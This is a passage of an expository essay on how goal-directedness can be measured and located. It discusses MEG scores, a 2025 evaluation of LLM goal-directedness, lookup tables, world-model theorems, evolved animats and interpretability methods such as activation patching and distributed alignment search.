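where the average covers the choices that the system really makes.

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, with cheese on one side, and turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting value of β makes the model predict a turn towards the cheese with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. When the mouse turns towards the cheese, the model gains log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits over guessing. When it turns away, the model loses 1.32 bits. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits per choice. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report this as 0.19. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

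Even with a score of 0.28, the evidence adds up over repeated choices. If the mouse turns towards the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that series of choices is about seven times as probable under the model as it would be if the mouse chose at random.

A mouse that turned *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.28, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that you could put a minus sign in front of such scores. The measure gives zero for any goal that the system's choices can't affect. To avoid the trivial utility function, they measure goal-directedness only with respect to chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the system's own actions. If they included the actions, every system that behaves predictably could get the maximum score.

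The result therefore depends on the variables the investigator chooses. If the mouse is seeking warmth and the investigator hasn't included temperature, the mouse may score low even though it pursues a goal on every trial. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating a low score as a lack of evidence about goals, not as evidence that there are none.

The measure can also favour the wrong goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid beside a cliff and reach any square in a goal region. When MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the region, the agent's score for its true goal fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. But when they let the method search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.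 An intervention that blocked the nearest squares would show whether the agent would go to the others instead.

MEG doesn't include such a test, because it measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour under the conditions that actually occur. The thermostat and the timer would get the same score from the quiet week's logs for the goal of keeping the room warm. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

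### Unwilling or unable

A low score can also mean that a system is bad at reaching its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

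For example, suppose a model has to build a tower from the two tallest blocks in a set. Picking blocks at random would give towers averaging 15 cm, and making full use of the model's ability to measure blocks would give towers averaging 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly could still score 1 if it made full use of the ability it had.

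Everitt and colleagues estimated the achievable result by testing each skill separately. Measurements in the tower task were noisy, so a model had to measure each block several times to get a good estimate. The researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it were equally accurate in the full task. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions they also had to build the towers, while the program randomly changed some of their actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

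The team tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even on tasks with five blocks or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models that estimated a single block's height reasonably well often took too few measurements when estimating height was only the first step of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

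"Willingness" may be the wrong word for what the method measures. Someone who can juggle and can ride a unicycle may be unable, rather than unwilling, to do both at once. However, Everitt and colleagues found that their measure agreed with more direct signs of effort, such as whether a model starts again after its tower falls.

The formula also takes the goal as given. A model that stops measuring early might lack motivation, or it might be pursuing a different goal, such as finishing quickly. To find out which, you could let the model measure without using extra steps and see whether the towers got taller.

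### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no refinement of these measures would make goal-directedness objective. In their grid with no cheese, the mouse scores zero on MEG because it can't affect whether it gets any. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so the measure still doesn't distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that isn't. They add a grid with a black hole, where the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. Whether it counts as "collecting" the black hole depends on how someone chooses to model its options.

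The grid with no cheese seems to be a problem of evidence, like the quiet week in the two heated rooms, when the thermostat and the timer did the same things. Putting cheese in the grid would solve it. Something similar works for the black hole, if you can move the hole somewhere the mouse could avoid it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's more fundamental objection concerns the *grain* of goals, or how specifically a goal is described. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece. It might want to eat the cheese now, claim it for later, or only stop being hungry. You can always make the description of a goal more specific by adding another condition, and they see no general way to decide where to stop. Their example is a tennis player who might want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin.

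They also object that these measures model a single agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and each can see which way the other goes. If one heads away from the cheese, it might be bluffing or it might have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, you need to know what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other mouse expects in turn. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially. This is a serious practical problem, but as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, being unable to measure something doesn't show that it is absent. In this case, an experimenter could also easily remove the other mouse and test the first one alone.

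Because of these difficulties and Bellot and colleagues' results, Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural tests with an examination of the system's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will help much, partly because they couldn't identify the tasks of small networks from their weights, and partly because they think a goal depends in part on the environment. So in their view, the measures show only how a system relates to somebody's model of it, and several models can be equally valid.

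But a relation can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, once the investigator has chosen the variables and the utility function, it is a fact about the mouse that assuming it wants cheese improves predictions by 0.28 bits per choice.

This is close to the view of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired MEG. The *intentional stance* is Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. You can take this stance towards anything, but it is only worth taking if it predicts better, or with much less effort, than a description of the parts. Rajcic and Søgaard infer from this that someone who follows Dennett has to give up objective measurement. But Dennett himself thought that the patterns the stance picks out could be real. An observer who ignores them will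 predict less well, or need much more effort to predict as well, whether or not the observer likes talking about goals.

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, support this by imagining a scientist who has no concept of a mind. She studies a small blob on the floor in front of two chutes that are 10 cm apart. In each trial, a ball falls from one of the chutes within five seconds, and in over 90 per cent of trials the blob is directly underneath that chute by then. She wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. Suppose it never moves faster than 2 cm a second. If it is going to reach the left-hand chute within five seconds, it must be within 4 cm of that chute after three. The midpoint between the chutes is 5 cm away, so the blob will be on the left.

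The scientist has predicted what the blob will do from where it will end up, without knowing anything about how it works. McGregor and Chrisley argue that when she learns what can and can't influence the blob, she will also need to attribute something like beliefs to it, because it will sometimes do what would have worked if the world had been different. The argument makes it harder to dismiss attributing goals as a human habit of seeing minds everywhere. But it doesn't establish which systems should count as having goals, since she could make similar predictions about a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

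### Cheese, or anything yellow?

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's mice finds cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. In an ordinary grid, its behaviour fits seeking cheese and seeking something yellow equally well. To separate the two, you could dye the cheese blue and put a yellow wooden block at the other end. If the mouse runs to the cheese, colour wasn't what mattered. If it runs to the block, you can watch what it does next. A mouse that bites the block, leaves it, and gradually stops approaching yellow objects was probably using yellow as a marker for food, as platelets use a sequence in collagen as a marker for an injury. A mouse that stays beside the block may have been after something yellow.

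Experiments can often settle how specific a goal is. You can test whether the mouse wants this particular piece of cheese by swapping it for another, and whether it only wants to stop being hungry by feeding it something else first. You could arrange for the tennis player's opponent to fall far behind, and see whether the player relaxes once victory is certain. No series of experiments will settle every such question, because you can always add another condition to the goal. But you can test which of two descriptions is better whenever they imply different behavior in a situation you can create.

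Some other disagreements would remain after any such experiment. You can't find out whether a mouse values cheese at 1 or at 100 if all its other values scale up in proportion. You can't refute someone who insists on the trivial utility function, though you can ask them to predict what the mouse will do tomorrow. Whether keeping a room warm counts as a "goal" depends on a definition, so opening more windows won't settle it.

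Some goals also always go together. Suppose a mouse has learned that food lies behind triangles with three equal sides. Every flat triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, so you can't draw one that shows whether the mouse is looking for equal sides or equal angles. You could cover the corners and see whether it still chose correctly, which might tell you which feature it uses to recognise the triangles, but it would go to the same triangles with either goal.

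## Does goal-directed behaviour require a particular structure inside the system?

Two systems can respond in the same way to every test and still work differently inside. The extreme case is a *lookup table*, which lists every possible situation with a response to each. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. To answer someone, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next line. It would talk as well as the people who wrote the lines, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

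You could replace a planner in the same way. Suppose a computer heats an office building. At each step it receives ten yes-or-no observations, such as whether a certain window is open, and decides which heaters to run by calculating how each option would affect the later temperature. If it runs for ten steps and makes no random choices, you could test it on every possible series of observations and record what it does. A machine that only looked up these records would run the heaters exactly as the planner does, without planning anything.

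The table would be very long because every possible history needs its own entry. Ten yes-or-no observations at each step can come out in 1,024 ways, so by the tenth step there are 1,024 to the power of 10 possible histories, a number with 31 digits. The first nine steps together add only about 0.1 per cent more entries.

### Is the table goal-directed?

The table runs the heaters as the planner would have, whatever you do to the building during the ten steps. The same counterfactuals about behaviour are true of both, so the table's behaviour is goal-directed by the definition we began with.

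The table can respond when somebody opens a window because it records what the planner would have done in a vast number of situations, nearly all of which will never arise. Some people would object that it only records an earlier goal-directed process, since the planner had to work out all the entries. But it differs from a recording of a pianist, which plays the same notes whatever happens in the room. The planner explains why the entries are good ones, much as a thermostat's designers explain why it switches on at a sensible temperature, but neither the planner nor the designers have to be there when the window opens.

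You can tell the table and the planner apart by intervening on their insides. Changing the planner's target from 20 degrees to 16 alters its behaviour in an enormous number of situations, whereas changing one entry in the table alters the table's behaviour only after one particular history. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, use a difference of this kind to say which systems could be candidates for consciousness. They require a system's variables to constrain one another in a way that shows up under intervention. A lookup table fails this test, and so does a metal strip that bends with the temperature, because the strip has only one variable at the level of detail they consider. Many thermostats rely on such a strip, so a test like this would probably be too strict as a test for goals.

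Size is also a good reason to ignore complete tables for anything as complicated as an animal. If each entry took up a single carbon atom, the table for the office building would weigh about 25 tonnes. With twenty steps instead of ten, it would weigh about 16,000 times as much as the Sun. But some tables are small enough to be useful. A thermostat's complete table has three lines: heat below 18 degrees, don't heat above 20, and otherwise carry on as before. Chess programs search through possible moves for most of the game, then look up perfect moves in a stored table once only a few pieces are left.

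### The agent structure problem

In 2019 the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Such an architecture has, roughly, information about the world, a goal, and a process that uses both to choose actions. The answer is no if any imaginable system counts, because the lookup table is a counterexample. Alex Altair, who studies the mathematics of agents, therefore asks under what conditions the answer is yes. In his formulation of this *agent structure problem*, he asks whether programs that do well across a wide range of environments, but are too short to contain a huge table, must come close to having an agent's structure. This is hard to prove without an agreed measure of how close a structure is to an agent's.

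Adam Shimi, another AI researcher, argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. People mostly ask whether an AI system is goal-directed in order to predict what it will do, including whether it will be safe. Two systems that always behave identically are equally safe, so Shimi wanted to call them equally goal-directed. One critic objected that equal safety doesn't imply equal goal-directedness, because a goal might be only one of several possible causes of the same behaviour, just as two patients with identical coughs can have different illnesses. Shimi accepted the criticism.

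Richard Ngo, who also works on AI, objected on more practical grounds. He doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behave identically unless both did basically the same thinking. The only exception he could see was an infinite lookup table, and he thought it misleading to draw conclusions about finite systems from infinite ones. He compared this to telling a rocket engineer that "length" is a bad concept because an engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light.

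Ngo's other example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The full program searches through many possible continuations, but one of its neural networks can play well without any search. It would be hard to tell from their moves that the two choose in different ways, but knowing that they do helps you predict what each will do in a position nobody has tried.

In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi credits Ngo's comments and takes a milder position. He still thinks behaviour is what matters, but says you probably have to know something about a system's structure to check whether it is goal-directed, because there may be no other feasible way to find out what it will do. The two sides would now give an investigator much the same advice. They still disagree about whether a lookup table has a goal, but Ngo thinks the case is too unlike anything we will encounter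 to shape our concepts. He may be right about that, but his claim that identical behaviour requires similar thinking is less certain, because it nearly restates Garrabrant's question.

### Recovering a world model from choices

It may be easier to prove that one part of an agent's structure is necessary. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, describe the need for a *world model* as one component of the agent structure problem. A world model is internal information about how the environment changes in response to actions. (Some people also use the term for things like video generators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.)

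In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem which they took to show that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can do without such models, because the world is its own best model. The theorem does little to counter Brooks's argument. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem shows only that certain regulators don't act at random, and that a regulator that did the same thing in every situation would satisfy it.

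Richens and colleagues prove something stronger. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. These probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and never chooses at random.
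- You can give the agent goals made up of a series of subgoals, or a choice between several such series. The number of subgoals in the longest series is the goal's *depth*.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. So δ = 0 means perfect, and δ = 0.1 means at least 90 per cent as good.

If these assumptions hold, you can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot stands on an icy floor, and when it tries to step right it succeeds with probability 0.75. You want to learn this number without seeing the ice. You give the robot the following goal:

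*Either flash a blue light and then try to step right 20 times from this square, succeeding at most k times, or flash a red light and do the same, succeeding more than k times.*

The robot has to commit with its first move. It should flash red if k is 5, because it will almost certainly succeed more than five times, and blue if k is 19. You repeat the question for every k from 0 to 20 and note where the answer changes. A perfect robot flashes red up to k = 14 and blue from k = 15, since the chance of at most 14 successes is 38 per cent and the chance of at most 15 is 59 per cent. Dividing 15 by 20 gives 0.75, which you can work out from the colour of the light without watching the robot walk.

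A less reliable robot might change colour a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. Longer goals make it more accurate. If P is the true probability, the theorem says that the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.75, this gives:

| Greatest depth n | 90% as good as the best agent | 10% as good as the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
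| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

An agent that is only a tenth as good as the best one at goals 10,001 steps deep must still tune its choices to the environment more finely than an agent that does well at depth 101, so competence at long tasks is the more demanding requirement. The bound is weaker in relative terms for rare events, so the agent may not need to learn about outcomes that almost never happen.

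Richens and colleagues prove that no part of a world model can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the very next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A thermostat that switches a heater on below 18 degrees is similar, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a model of the room inside it.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

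The result complements work on finding an agent's reward. If you know a system's goal and how its environment works, you can work out what it should do. If you know its behaviour and its environment, you can try to work out its goal, as Amin and Singh did. Here you work out the environment from the goal and the behaviour. Each inference needs two of the three, so the theorem doesn't help with a system whose goals nobody knows.

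### Chance, hidden surroundings and memory

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, an agent could toss a coin between the red and blue lights, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them.

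Cifuentes explains this odd result. The goals are about the real states, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing it. After the first move, its best strategy is mostly to wander at random, and only the choice between red and blue depends on the hidden probability. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it could be a perfect agent without knowing anything about the underlying world. So what an agent must know depends heavily on the kind of goals it can pursue.

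An agent that can't see everything may also need a memory. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask how different its memory must be in environments that call for different actions. For example, a robot might work in one of two warehouses that look the same at a certain junction. The exit is on the left in the first warehouse and on the right in the second. The robot always reaches the junction, and its only penalty is one point for a wrong turn. If it loses at most 0.1 points on average in each warehouse, it must turn left at least 90 per cent of the time in the first and at most 10 per cent of the time in the second. Since the junction looks the same, only the robot's memory can account for this difference of at least 80 percentage points. Its memories in the two warehouses must therefore differ by at least 0.8 on a scale where 0 means that they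 are identically distributed and 1 means that they never overlap.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves similar results for agents that do well on average rather than on every goal. If two histories call for opposite and confident choices, an agent that treats them as the same must make mistakes after at least one of them. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Even a perfect agent's choices, like experiments, generally leave some counterfactuals about its environment unresolved.

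One of these results seems to come close to answering Garrabrant's question. Nayebi shows that if two agents make all the distinctions that a set of tasks requires, and no others, their memories must match except for how the states are labelled. But the condition "and no others" excludes the lookup table, since it keeps every history separate. The memory results are true of the table too, because they require only that its place in the list be different after different histories.

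### A map, or a book of directions

The theorems show that you can extract information about the environment from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues note that they have not proved that the agent contains a model and consults it. Their result concerns a model encoded in the policy, whatever the agent uses to choose its actions, and it holds for any architecture, including a lookup table.

Harwood and colleagues measure how much information a policy carries about the environment when it is the best one for a single known reward. With n states and m actions, it carries n log m bits if every possible environment was equally likely beforehand. With 10 states and 2 actions, for instance, there are 1,024 policies that choose an action for each state. Learning which one is best leaves 1/1,024 of the possible environments, which amounts to 10 bits. That is little compared with the 180 separate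 probabilities needed to describe the environment fully.

One of those 1,024 policies is to take the first action in every state, and a brick resting on the button for that action would follow it. If you were told that this policy was the best one for your environment, you would learn 10 bits about the environment, but they would come from the fact that the policy is the best one, not from anything inside the brick. Harwood and colleagues are therefore right to make no claim about the form that an internal model takes.

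To satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a system must be able to change what it does when you give it a new goal. A brick can't do this, but a book of directions might. A taxi driver with no map could use a book that lists the best turn from every junction to every destination. You could reconstruct much of the street plan from the book, even though it contains no map. If a road closes, a driver with a map can cross out one line and find new routes to everywhere, while the driver with the book has to replace every direction that used that road.

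The difference shows up in behaviour if the city keeps changing. If any of 50 roads might close, a complete set of books would need a volume for each of the 2^50 combinations, which is more than a quadrillion volumes. According to Richens and colleagues, earlier work by Richens and Everitt found that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned a causal model of it, which is more than an agent needs to pursue new goals in a fixed environment. That result is still about what information the agent has, and a big enough library would contain the same information. But no taxi could carry that library, so the more changes a real driver copes with, the more reason we have to expect that the driver has something that works like a map.

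To find out whether a system uses its information as a map, you have to change the information inside it and see whether many of its choices change to match.

### Equally good networks with different structures

Some experimental evidence suggests that different structures can produce the same success. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017), simulated creatures called animats evolved in a small world where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its "brain" had at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, and started with no connections. Animats that did the task more successfully left more offspring, and random mutations changed the wiring.

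Albantakis describes 50 separate runs of 60,000 generations each, thirteen of which ended with animats that never made a mistake. In six of these thirteen, the brain had recurrent connections, which let signals travel back to elements they had already passed through. The other seven had none, so perfect performance on this task didn't require feedback within the brain. However, the thirteen strains had evolved various strategies and didn't all behave alike. The experiment therefore shows that several structures can reach the same outcome, but not that they can produce identical behaviour.

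The animats didn't need much of a world model either. In a similar task, researchers measured how much information the brains of larger animats carried about features such as a block's size and direction, beyond what the sensors showed at that moment. They found about 0.6 bits, less than the one bit it takes to record a yes-or-no answer. Albantakis adds that being able to read such information out of a brain doesn't show that the brain uses it.

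Albantakis also sets the recurrent brains apart on the basis of integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. According to the theory, only a brain whose parts affect one another forms a single thing with its own boundaries, and only such a thing could have goals that mean something *to it*. Someone who rejects the theory has little reason to accept this. The claim is also about what a goal means to the animat rather than how the animat behaves, and animats both with and without recurrent brains catch the small blocks.

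Structure mattered more when the task was harder. Animats that had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5 needed more memory, and they evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis points out that a brain without feedback could in principle solve any such task given enough elements and time, but the animats were limited in both. As with the taxi driver's library, the need for a particular structure seems to come from doing a difficult job with limited resources, not from the behaviour alone.

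### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock think that a larger *field* around a goal-directed system guides it, and that looking for the source of direction inside the system is a mistake. A bacterium swims up a gradient of sugar in the water, and a torpedo follows the sound that spreads out from a ship. The field explains plasticity and persistence because it covers a wide area. If a current knocks the bacterium off course, it is still in the gradient, which still leads to the sugar.

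Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a goal has to be completely encoded inside a system. Besides the mouse that finds cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, they mention an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star, who learns from an astronomer that she is really going to Venus. Venus could be her goal without anything inside her representing it as Venus. This seems right about how we describe goals, but explaining why she steers left rather than right involves the bright point she sees and her intention to reach it. Both would be the same if she had never met the astronomer.

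Rajcic and Søgaard support their doubts with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals leave no distinctive trace in the weights, because a network can do the same task in so many ways. Yet the weights completely determine what such a network does, so you could presumably tell which task it had learned by giving it examples from both and counting its mistakes. In that case, the weights did contain the information and the classifiers failed to extract it, which Rajcic and Søgaard admit might be partly due to the classifiers themselves.

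The usual reply to McShea and Babcock is that a system must be built to respond to its field. A grain of sand in the same water doesn't swim towards the sugar. A bacterium with altered receptors might swim away from it, so two bacteria in the same field can move in opposite directions. Many goals, such as a mathematician's goal of proving a conjecture, also have no external field. McShea and Babcock answer that a want can act as a field inside the brain, directing the smaller thoughts and movements within it. This may describe wanting well, but it puts the source of direction back inside the mathematician.

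A thermostat needs both the temperature of the surrounding air and a setting on its dial. It responds to the air temperature, but you have to look at the dial to find out whether its target is 20 degrees or 18.

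## How is a mechanism found when it is spread over many parts?

Investigators usually look for a mechanism by taking the system apart, either physically or conceptually. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe two steps. *Decomposition* divides what a system does into smaller tasks. Keeping a room warm, for example, requires measuring the temperature, comparing it with a target, and producing heat. *Localisation* then assigns each task to a part, in this case the metal strip, the contact it closes, or the heater.

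This works best in systems that Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, called *nearly decomposable*. His example, from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, but the whole building takes days. So for an hour or two you can study one room as if the others didn't exist. Over several days, you can give each room a single temperature and ignore the cubicles. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions, neither simplification would work.

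You also have to decide which parts belong to the mechanism. The box on the wall might contain a lamp that lights up when the heater is on, and a screw that holds the box in place. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test he called *mutual manipulability*. A part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part. The metal strip passes because the room gets too hot or too cold if you hold the strip still, and the strip moves if you open a window so that the thermostat has more to do. The lamp fails because the room stays just as warm without it. The screw fails because it does nothing different when the heating comes on, although the box might fall and break if you took the screw out.

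Neuroscientists disagree about how well this approach suits the brain. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, Kevin Mitchell objects that neurons don't do anything in isolation, and that tightly controlled experiments make them seem more specialised than they are. The philosopher Aliya Rumana replies that finding a location is only a first step. Brain scans show activity in a region of the right frontal lobe when people have to halt a movement they have already begun. That activity doesn't explain how they stop, but it led researchers to look at the region's connections. In 2004, Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that the command to stop takes a shorter route than the command to move, and so catches up with it. Rumana is probably right that localisation often helps in this way, but it can do so only if testing the parts one by one reveals where to look.

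### Parts that stand in for each other

Suppose a room has two thermostats, and either can switch on the heater by itself. If you remove either one and leave the other in place, the room stays at 20 degrees. If you remove both, the room goes cold. Someone who tested only one at a time would find that neither thermostat makes any difference.

In the room with 200 metal strips, a good enough thermometer would have detected the effect of removing one. Removing one of two complete thermostats has no detectable effect, so you have to remove both, or disable one and then test the other. This is easy with two parts, but a system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so you need some idea of which parts could replace which to narrow the search.

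Language models also have backup components. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when experimenters disabled another one. Disabling a component can therefore mislead an experimenter in the same way a brain lesion can.

### A goal stored across two units

Redundant parts can each do the whole job. In a *shared code*, no single part carries the information at all. Imagine a small network with a goal g, which is +1 if it is heading for the kitchen and −1 if it is heading for the garden. It also keeps track of an irrelevant feature n, which is +1 if the lights are on and −1 if they are off. It stores both in two units:

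h₁ = (g + n)/√2

h₂ = (g − n)/√2

The output is the sign of h₁ + h₂. In this sum n cancels out, leaving √2 × g, so the network always heads for its goal.

To find where the goal is stored, we can use *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run. The goal is the kitchen in the first run and the garden in the second, and the lights are on in both.

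| | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run (g = +1, n = +1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | kitchen |
| Second run (g = −1, n = +1) | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 | garden |
| First run, with h₁ copied from the second | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| First run, with h₂ copied from the second | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | neither |
| First run, with the (1, 1) component copied | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 | garden |

Copying either unit alone leaves the network with no preference. The last row copies a component that spans both units. Any pair of values splits into a component along the direction (1, 1), where both units have the same value, and a component along (1, −1), where they have opposite values. The first run splits into (0.71, 0.71) plus (0.71, −0.71), and the second into (−0.71, −0.71) plus (0.71, −0.71). Replacing only the first run's (1, 1) component with the second run's gives (0, −1.41), and the network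 heads for the garden.

Patching single units can also give a clear but wrong answer. Suppose the lights are off in the second run, so that its units hold −1.41 and 0. Copying h₁ now sends the network to the garden, and copying h₂ does nothing. An experimenter who used only this pair of runs would conclude that h₁ stores the goal. If the lights were off in the first run and on in the second, they would conclude that h₂ does. Copying the (1, 1) component works in every case and leaves n unchanged.

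### Matching a network to a simple model

We knew to try the direction (1, 1) because we had written the equations. In a trained network, the right direction might combine hundreds of units, and nobody knows it in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, a method to search for it.

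The search starts with a guess about the algorithm, which they call the high-level model. One of their networks receives four objects and decides whether the two pairs are alike in a certain way. The answer for (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs consist of identical objects. The answer for (A, B, C, D) is also true, because neither pair does, and for (A, B, C, C) it is false. The natural algorithm checks whether the first pair is the same, checks whether the second pair is the same, and compares the results. To find out whether the network does this as well, the method works roughly as follows:

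1. Run the network on a base input, such as (A, A, B, B), and a source input, such as (C, D, E, E). Record the activity of one layer each time.
2. Rotate both records, which means describing them by new axes that can each combine many units. In the two-unit network, the right rotation would make (1, 1) one of the axes.
3. Pick some of the new axes to stand for "the first pair is the same". Copy the values on those axes from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
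4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. The first pair now counts as different and the second as the same, so its answer changes from true to false.
5. Adjust the rotation a little to bring the network's answer closer to the high-level model's, and repeat with many other inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same answer. If they agree after every possible intervention, the high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the high-level model then gives the same answer as translating first and intervening on the high-level model.

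In a network with 16 units in each layer, the search found a perfect match in the first layer. A search limited to groups of whole units reached 60 per cent, and the whole-unit match closest to the learned rotation reached 73 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The rotated match fell to 57 per cent in the second layer and 50 per cent in the third, presumably because the network had already combined the two results by then. These scores may be slightly too high because they come from the same data that trained the rotation.

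The researcher still has to choose how many axes each variable gets, although a later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. The researcher also has to supply the algorithm, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". This strategy has the same weakness as the devaluation test, where the experimenter has to guess what the rat is pressing for.

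A search this flexible might find a match for any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues tested this by looking for a variable that recorded which object came first, and the score stayed close to chance. They also ran the search on untrained networks that couldn't do the task. It found nothing when the layers were small, but the score rose above chance when the layers were far larger than the input. So a good score is weaker evidence when there are many units to search through, and there are now proofs that a match can be too easy to obtain.

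Even a perfect score can leave it unclear which variable the model stores. In another experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The search found axes that perfectly matched the variable "the first word implies the second". But Geiger and colleagues could split those axes into one group for each word, with up to 98 per cent accuracy, so the model had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same kind of split reached only about 51 per cent for "the first pair is the same" in the earlier network, so that network seems to store the relation.

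*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. If a sentence says that Mary and John go to a shop and John gives some milk to somebody, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. It does this using information about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers looked for this information in one layer's *attention heads*, the parts that move information between words. Swapping the information in the heads' combined output had the predicted effect about 48 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for the two most important heads together and 0 per cent for each head alone.

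This doesn't prove that the heads share a code as the two units do. A swap counts only if it changes the model's answer, so a single head might carry the information but have too little influence to change it, just as one metal strip is too weak to warm a room. Wu and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

### Patches that open a new route

A patch can produce the expected output without using the mechanism that normally produces it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three units that repeats its input. The first unit copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The third also copies the input, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third.

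| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

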